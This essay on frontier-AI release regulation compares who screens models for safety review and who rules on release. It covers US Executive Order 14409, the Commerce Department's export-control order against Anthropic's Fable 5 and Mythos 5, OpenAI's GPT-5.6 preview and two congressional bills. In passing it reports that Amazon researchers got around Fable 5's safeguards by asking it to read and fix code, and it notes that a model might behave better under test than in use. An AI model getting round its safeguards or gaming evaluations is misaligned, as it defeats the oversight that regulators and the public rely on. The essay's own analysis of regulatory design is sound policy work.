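# Should one body both choose which frontier AI models get a full safety review and rule on their release?

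## How an approval divides into screening, review and ruling

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some officials, legislators and researchers want a government body to approve such models before release. A government that sets up such a scheme must decide who chooses which models get a full safety review and who rules, after the review, on whether a model may be released. It could assign both decisions to one body or divide them between two.

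There are too many new models and too few reviewers to examine every model in depth, so someone has to choose which ones get a full review. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations at about 30 in April 2025. It forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median implies about 135 more models in under four years, or about three a month, with more added each year than the year before. The forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023, so its exact figures are uncertain.

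The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). (It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) A loan brings this year's funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The unit's British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Even a well-funded agency would struggle to hire people who can test these models properly, because most of them work for private companies. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call such people the scarcest resource and add that no institution, public or private, has yet done this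 testing at scale.

### Approval regulation and its three steps

The general name for such a scheme is approval regulation. Under the definition in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The definition excludes a duty to test and report without a power to refuse, and barriers to entry unrelated to test results. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for frontier AI, has a similar definition and explicitly places the burden of proof on the firm, which may not market the product, or in some cases even develop it, until experiments have demonstrated its safety. Drug and aircraft regulators work in roughly this way.

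A regulator's power to refuse approval changes what firms do long before the regulator uses it. The regulator probably wants more proof than a firm would otherwise gather, so the firm runs more tests. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of approval regulation to this testing. If that holds for AI, selecting a model for review is expensive for its developer even when the model passes.

Approval of a frontier model has three steps: screening, full review and ruling.

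Screening means deciding which models must undergo a full safety review and which may go ahead without one. Sending a model on to full review is called a referral. The screener has to rely on evidence that is easy to gather and available early, such as the amount of computation used in training, the developer's own test results or a short run of benchmarks. The standard of proof has to be low, since the screener asks only whether the model might be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, builds this low standard into its definition of frontier AI. It proposes rules for models that could have dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will. The screener also has to settle what counts as a new model, because developers and their customers keep modifying models after training and, as Carpenter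 and Ezell point out, a modification can change the risk.

Full review is the detailed examination of a referred model, and it produces the evidence for the ruling. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator lists the requirements a model must meet before release, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. After training, the experiments are run and the regulator checks the results. This takes time, access to the model and valid tests, which are the hardest to get. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008. Those stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. Training might also teach a model to behave better under test than in use.

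The ruling, or adjudication, is the binding decision, after full review, to allow, restrict or forbid a model's release. Because it can keep a product off the market, it calls for the whole record, the developer's response to that record and a higher standard of proof than a referral does. UK merger control has this structure. Under its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority refers a merger on a "realistic prospect" of harm to competition, a deliberately lower standard than the "balance of probabilities" on which it rules.

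The merger standard would need adapting for AI. A merger authority must find harm more likely than not to forbid a deal, so evenly balanced evidence leads to clearance, whereas the same evidence would keep an AI model off the market if the developer had to demonstrate safety. Carpenter and Ezell also treat it as an open problem whether anyone can attach probabilities to the harms of frontier AI. If they are right, "more likely than not" is of little use as a standard, and a ruling would have to rest on whether the model met a list of stated requirements. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, asks the American government at least to state its evidentiary standard and to choose from a closed list of outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power.

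### A worked example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and nobody knows which 10. The screener refers 9 of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so the reviewers carry out 27 full reviews instead of 100. After review, the body that rules blocks 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 2 of the 18 safe ones.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Dangerous | Safe | All |
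|---|---|---|---|
| Released without full review | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Released after full review | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Blocked after full review | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Two dangerous models reach the public, and two safe ones do not. One of the dangerous models was never reviewed. The other went through full review, but either the reviewers or the body that ruled on its release made a mistake.

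If *s* is the share of dangerous models that the screener refers, and *r* is the share of those that the ruling then blocks, the scheme stops *s* × *r* of all dangerous models, here 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Since *r* is at most 1, the scheme can never stop a larger share than *s*, and even perfect reviewers would have stopped only 9 of the 10.

Wrongly clearing a model at the screening step is therefore worse than wrongly referring one. Referring a safe model delays its release and takes up staff time, but the ruling usually corrects the mistake (16 of the 18 are eventually released). A dangerous model that the screener clears is released without further review. This is the main reason to keep the standard for referral low.

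In the table, 73 of the 90 models released go out on the screener's decision alone. Declining to refer a model amounts to approving it, so the screener holds the power over most releases, even if a different body issues every formal ruling. No one can say how lopsided a real scheme would be, because the share of frontier models that are dangerous and the tests' miss rate are both unknown.

### Automatic and discretionary screens

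An automatic screen refers every model above a fixed, measurable mark for full review. The mark is usually a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York chose 10²⁶. According to De Mooy, compute is attractive because regulators can measure it, developers know it before training starts, and it depends on expensive hardware. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think compute is a poor measure of danger, but in *Beyond FLOPs* they still want some bright line, because a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers unsure whether their models were covered.

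They complain that a compute threshold catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the capability for a fraction of the computation. New York's legislators anticipated this and included such models. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold. Another problem is that the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, would catch a steadier number, with a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

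Compute can still be used for screening. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) judged it the most suitable metric then available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but warned against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter that should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. On this view, a ruling on release needs different evidence from a referral for full review, even if the same people make both.

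A discretionary screen depends on an official's judgment of what a model can do. In the current American framework, set out in the White House's June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of cyber capability. Participation is voluntary and the order creates no licence. An official with this discretion can pick out a small model with one alarming skill, which no compute threshold would do. But discretion also makes it harder for developers to predict which models will be reviewed. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model, yet the framework remains confidential, as CBS News reported in *White House framework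 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Whether one body can safely do both jobs depends heavily on the kind of screen. When a number triggers the review, no official has yet formed a view of the model, so whoever rules later has no earlier judgment to defend. An official who has looked at a model and found it worrying enough to refer has taken a position, and may find it hard to drop. Lawyers call this prejudgment, meaning that a decision-maker leans towards an outcome before hearing the case. A purely automatic screen would remove most of the problem, but it would miss small, dangerous models. A screen that mixes the two kinds brings some discretion back. European legislators chose such a mixture, with a threshold that developers may contest and a power for the European Commission to add models below it.

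### Four ways to assign the two jobs

The dual role means doing both the screening and the ruling. In its simplest form, one official both refers a model for full review and rules on its release.

A single body can also do both jobs but assign each step to different people. At the CMA, for instance, an inquiry group of independent panel members decides the merger cases that the authority has referred for in-depth investigation. Lawyers use the term "separation of functions" for keeping those who investigate or bring a case apart from those who decide it.

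A legislature can go further and create two bodies. Under Canadian competition law, the Competition Bureau investigates and the Competition Tribunal decides. Such a division can weaken over time, though. Goldman and Joneja, in *The Institutional Design of Canadian Competition Law*, describe how the functions of the commissioner who heads the Bureau became more important to businesses over several years, while the Tribunal's role shrank relative to the Bureau's, partly because of changes to the law.

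Finally, the body that screens and reviews may have no power to forbid anything and must ask a court to do it. A judge who had no part in the referral then rules.

The number of bodies in these arrangements is a poor guide to how independent their decisions are. Two offices under one political superior may be less separate than two teams inside an independent body. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, at least one of which had been tested by CAISI, a part of that department. According to Transformer, people close to the president made the decision, and CAISI's tests had little influence on it. The White House had also removed a new head of CAISI after four days in the job. Later that year, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same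 president can dismiss both the person who refers models for full review and the person who rules on their release, putting them in separate offices does little to protect developers or the public. Two teams in one independent body may protect them better if their members keep their posts whatever they decide.

Hardly anyone has written directly about whether one body should both screen frontier models and rule on them. De Mooy comes close by asking for a stated standard of proof and an appeal to another government authority. Nguyen and colleagues want to divide functions, but the ones they would separate are writing safety specifications, building test infrastructure and carrying out evaluations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares a proposed AI regulator with the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which can investigate its members, judge them and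 shut them out of the market. It warns that the new regulator could gain comparable power over a model's release, but its concern is with combined powers in general, and it doesn't separately discuss the decision to refer a model for full review.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from older fields. Competition lawyers have studied the design of their institutions for years, as in Trebilcock and Iacobucci's *Designing Competition Law Institutions* (2010). Regulators of drugs and medical devices have long experience of sorting products and then approving them. They also have an advantage over AI reviewers because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, a drug regulator usually knows most of what can go wrong with a drug and where to look for it.

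## The United States in 2026: Executive Order 14409 and the Commerce Department's order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It assigns one official to screen frontier models and sets up a voluntary review, but it gives nobody the power to rule on a release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Together, the two measures are the closest the United States has come to approving frontier models before release.

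### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Trump gave three officials 60 days to design the scheme: the Treasury secretary; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), acting for the Secretary of War; and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

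Their first task, under section 3(a) of the White House order, was to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was weak at hacking would fall below it. The order clearly assigns the NSA director to set the threshold, but it is vague about who decides whether a particular model meets it, saying only "the Federal Government".

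Under Section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". That period ends when selected companies get the model, and the public may wait longer. The order has no default rule for what happens to a model if the reviewing body misses its deadline. On paper none is needed, because developers don't have to submit their models and can release them at any time.

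The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. This is the closest the order comes to a ruling, because it determines who may use a model first. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that the clause could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models before their competitors.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5(a) expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export-control law without breaching the text of the order, though doing so would fit badly with its spirit.

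Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If reviewers overran the 30 days or applied the threshold inconsistently, a developer could not sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, says Trump left open how to define a covered model, how to fund the work, and which organisations would do the technical part. It adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out.

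### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Testers from the government and Anthropic had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

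At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from letting any foreign national use either model without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

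Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. BIS had sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model before. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that no interagency review took place.

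Nobody had screened Fable 5 the way the executive order describes, because the NSA's benchmark was not due until August. The Commerce Department's order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

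Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. That standard concerns who might use a model, but the known evidence was about how well the safeguards held. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described only one narrow technique, and only verbally, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. This is the developer's own account, and the government has published nothing to check it against. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's complaint that Amazon had raised the problem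 and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

On 18 June, six days after the order, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. The members follow AI closely, but they still had to ask who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

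In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users regained access to the model the next day.

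In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own assessors thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the order. The order could still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have a hole, but how the review influenced the ruling remains unexplained.

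Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, employs Canadian developers in Canada, who lost access at once. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never decided whether the department may use export controls in this way.

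Another of Anthropic's disputes suggests how a court might have ruled, and how long it might have taken. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. In late August Judge Rita Lin held the designation unlawful and rejected what she called an "empty invocation of national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A developer can therefore win such a case, but a ruling that takes five months is of little use to a company whose model may be out of date by then, and negotiation got Fable 5 back in under three weeks.

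### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asked it to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

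On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It assessed the model as below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Nobody has published the government's measure, so outsiders can't tell whether officials disagreed with that assessment or used a lower threshold.

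CAISI ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the model a green light. A White House official disputed the term, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the general release on 9 July.

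The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to ask. But the company had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight, and it waited 11 days for an answer after the preview began.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework by the August deadline but declined to publish it. Most of what is known about it comes from people who attended a briefing on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one that outsiders can use but not download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The officials did not define either the capabilities or the risks. The framework excludes open models. During the 30 days, the government has to keep the model in a high-security environment and log who gains access to it. Various officials carry out the review, rather than a single office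 or agency.

Companies at the briefing could not photograph the document, so they now work from memory. One source told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting, that developers are supposed to know when they are making a new frontier model, which is far from a measured threshold. That definition may work for the few companies that talk to the White House every week. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers, most of whom were not at the briefing, worry that the rules will entrench the large ones. In September, a coalition of groups from left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

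The administration has said little in defence of this secrecy. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official argued only that the White House need not share a document widely just because it is unclassified. But there is a decent security case for some of the secrecy. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain methods that an attacker could use. A foreign intelligence service that knew the threshold would learn something about what the NSA finds dangerous, and a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy, who is otherwise critical, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and points out that governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

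These reasons apply to the benchmark but hardly to the rest of the framework, such as who takes part in a review, when the 30 days start or what a developer can do if it disagrees. An adversary gains little from knowing these details, and Trump's order doesn't classify them. De Mooy notes that American export controls long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment.

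### What has changed since the autumn

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised four layers of control over their models: internal monitoring, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Accord is not legally enforceable, and its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, leaves open whether the steps should later become law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

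The Accord moves away from government review. Each company monitors its own models and its directors oversee fixes, so the developer in effect both chooses which models get a full review and rules on their release. An auditor hired by the developer checks its work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the change since June as a move in the opposite direction, towards what the president called self-policing. But Trump did not revoke the June order, and the Commerce Department kept its export-control powers.

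On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities. Its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, said a month later that the group would soon set out every federal law that already applies to AI developers, as reported in The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On 3 December the administration and the signatories agreed on the first deadlines, none of which concerns the release of a particular model. The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

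The four arrangements compare as follows.

| | Who picks out the model | Who rules on release | Standard | Published reasons | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce, after Amazon's report | Lutnick | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Legal ground known through the press, no evidence | Negotiation with Lutnick, or a lawsuit |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Two White House offices | Unclear; the White House denies that anyone did | "Mythos-like" capability | None | Negotiation |
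| Order and August framework | NSA director sets the threshold | Nobody | Classified benchmark | None required | No right to sue under the order |
| Accord, September | The developer | The developer | Each company's own controls | None required | None |

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the charge most fully. The left-leaning think tank argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does, because the president decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that, without oversight, a president could abuse this power by secretly naming one party's national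 committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, or by holding back one company's model to favour a competitor in which his family had invested.

The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of politics. Its analysts dislike the idea of approving AI models the way drugs are approved, but they consider the present arrangement worse. Congress would define a statutory regulator's powers, and the regulator would have to give public reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Companies dealing with the White House have none of these protections.

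The administration answers that participation is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. On the text alone, this is correct. Under the definition of approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell use, a regulator must be able to refuse approval, and section 3 gives no official that power.

The events of June are harder to reconcile with that answer. For 18 days Anthropic legally needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two models. In the GPT-5.6 case, the company submitted to tests and released its model once officials were satisfied, which is the other half of approval regulation. Kessler connected the two when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of developers who ignore the process in the June order, and that the industry is now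 aware of this. Because Kessler controls that penalty, his answer makes it difficult to keep calling the review voluntary.

Still, "system" is too strong a word. Both cases came before the framework was finished and may turn out to be improvisations. The framework leaves out open models and appears likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. It also does nothing about Chinese developers, who don't need what one source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the government's "good graces".

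The export-control power also has a practical limit, because it applies to foreign nationals. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. The company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship. A developer that could verify nationality might comply with a similar letter and keep serving American customers. The order's legal basis is also in doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of laws written for the transfer of sensitive technology, since Lutnick applied them to the mere use of a model.

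The US system is probably best described as a veto that officials can use at their discretion against the leading closed developers, with a voluntary review attached. Companies that could face the veto have good reason to act as if they needed a licence, but they do not get the known test or the right to contest a decision that licence applicants normally have.

### What keeps screening and ruling apart

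Formally, the two jobs are well separated. The NSA, part of the Department of War, sets the threshold for screening, and BIS, part of the Commerce Department, can restrict a model. An NSA director who considers a model dangerous cannot forbid its release, and the Commerce secretary does not have to agree with the director. If separate agencies were enough to prevent prejudgment, the American arrangement would do better than most.

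In practice, some of the same officials help choose which models get a full review and influence their release. The National Cyber Director, whose office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, also advises the NSA director on the threshold. Commerce officials had to be consulted on the design of the screening scheme. Their secretary, Lutnick, imposed the restriction on Anthropic and judged whether the company had done enough to have it removed, and Anthropic had to take its objections to him. In the Fable case, one department, Commerce, chose the model, assessed it and ruled on it, through two units that both answered to Lutnick.

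No published rule bars an official who helped designate a model from taking part in a later decision to restrict it. None requires stronger evidence for a restriction than for a designation, or entitles the developer to see what the NSA found. The August framework may contain such rules, but only the people at the briefing would know, and a developer that wasn't invited couldn't rely on them. All the officials involved also serve under the same president.

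The critics disagree about how much power the government should have over releases, but they agree that Congress should define it. Anthropic also agrees, and said on the day of the order that it supports letting the government block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statutory process. Several members of Congress have since drafted bills to create such a process.

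## American proposals that give both steps to one office

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an office in the Commerce Department to screen frontier models and rule on their release. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the bill with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent on 19 December 2024, eighteen months before the department acted against Anthropic. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended. It is still the clearest American example of the dual role because one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, would have decided both which models to review and which to prohibit.

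The Under Secretary could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model that deceived its users but was no help to a weapon-maker or a hacker would probably have passed. Eight agencies, including the NSA and BIS, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office's budget, according to the copy of the Act in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, was $50 million, five times CAISI's regular funding. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on pay and dismissal. That would have helped it compete with private companies for scarce experts, but it would also have made those experts easier to dismiss if they disagreed with the Under Secretary.

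### One model's route through the 2024 bill

The bill would apply to a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if Americans could use it, whether the developer sold access or offered the model as a free download. It would therefore cover the open models that the White House's August 2026 framework leaves out. It would not cover a smaller model with one alarming skill, and the Under Secretary could not add one. Only Congress could change the definition, on recommendations that the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider at least every two years.

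Before release, the developer must run an evaluation that the Under Secretary designs. It measures how much the model adds to what a person could do to create a threat without access to any covered frontier model. This baseline is strict because a developer could not defend its model by showing that a competitor's covered model, already on sale, was just as dangerous. Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June 2026, and it would have carried little weight under the bill if the other models were also above the threshold.

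The developer then sends its test results to the Under Secretary with a written notice that it wants to deploy the model. The Under Secretary then "may initiate a review". If there is no review, the model is released on the basis of the developer's own test.

If the Under Secretary opens a review, the office has 90 days from when it accepts the notice, which could be later than when the notice arrives. The office assesses the developer's results against a standard rubric written in advance, and the Under Secretary decides whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. The office can demand more material, but the bill does not expressly authorize it to repeat the tests itself. A developer that tested carelessly, or that trained its model to do well on a known test, might therefore pass.

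The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment if they find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and must tell the developer within five days of the end of the review. The developer is entitled to an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary considers appropriate. The bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to approve a model with conditions or for only some users. In practice, a developer would probably use the feedback to change the model and then request a re-review, which the same Under Secretary must complete within another 90 days.

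The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that lost at every stage could wait about 280 days for a final answer, and would probably have a newer model to submit by then. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and breaches of the Act's other duties would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

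### Discretion without a standard

The bill has a test for prohibiting a model but none for opening a review, whereas the CMA needs a realistic prospect of harm before it refers a merger. The Under Secretary could therefore have reviewed every model, or only those of a developer that had fallen out of favour, without giving a reason. Nobody could have appealed against a decision to let a model through. The office's annual report to Congress would have had to cover the number of reviews and their outcomes, but not the number of models released without one. In the invented example of 100 models, Congress would have seen figures for the 27 full reviews but might never have heard about the other 73.

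The bill allowed the Under Secretary to review every covered model or only selected ones. Prejudgment would have been a minor problem if the Under Secretary reviewed them all, but selective reviews carry more risk of it.

The re-review is harder to justify, because by then the Under Secretary has explained to the developer why the model is too dangerous to release. If the developer comes back with better safeguards, the Under Secretary can approve them without admitting a mistake. But if the developer argues that the original decision was wrong, the Under Secretary would have to admit a mistake to agree, and is the person least likely to do so.

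Appeals go to the Secretary of Commerce, who is a new decision-maker but hardly a detached one, since he or she heads the department that issued the prohibition. The Secretary may change the prohibition as he or she "considers appropriate". Because the bill sets no criteria for this decision, a Secretary could lift a sound prohibition to please a company as easily as he or she could lift an unsound one. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic's appeal would have gone to Secretary Lutnick.

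No clause in the bill expressly let a developer challenge a prohibition in court. The bill gave the district courts a role only when the Attorney General asked them to enforce it. A developer could probably have sued anyway under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, since the bill did not rule that out. Challenging a decision to open a review, or a failure to open one, would have been much harder because a judge would have had no standard to apply.

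The bill also lacks a clear default rule. It forbids the release of a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but it does not require a developer to wait out the 90 days. Under a literal reading, a developer could release its model the day after giving notice. The senators almost certainly did not intend this, since they called the process a pre-deployment review, and the Commerce Department could have closed the gap by regulation.

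### The American AI Security Act

A newer bill before Congress, the American AI Security Act, comes from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. On the day of Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI, he complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

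Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* reported. Developers could generally release a model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the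 developer could go ahead.

This is only partly a dual role. Every covered model would get a review, so nobody would pick out individual models, and the Commerce Department would lead in writing the regulations that define "covered". But the NSA would help shape those regulations and would then, in effect, rule on each model, because its recommendation would be a condition of release.

Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 reports how a developer could appeal a recommendation, or who would settle a dispute about whether a model is covered. Such disputes would probably be common, because someone would have to decide whether each update was a substantial modification. If that person worked at the NSA, the agency would both refer updated models for review and rule on them.

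Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that deals with the NSA, which may help explain his choice of agency. He has argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has plenty of cleared experts on hacking, but it is less obviously qualified to judge biological risks, for which the 2024 bill required staff with expertise in biotechnology. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would have its own uses for a model with exceptional hacking skills.

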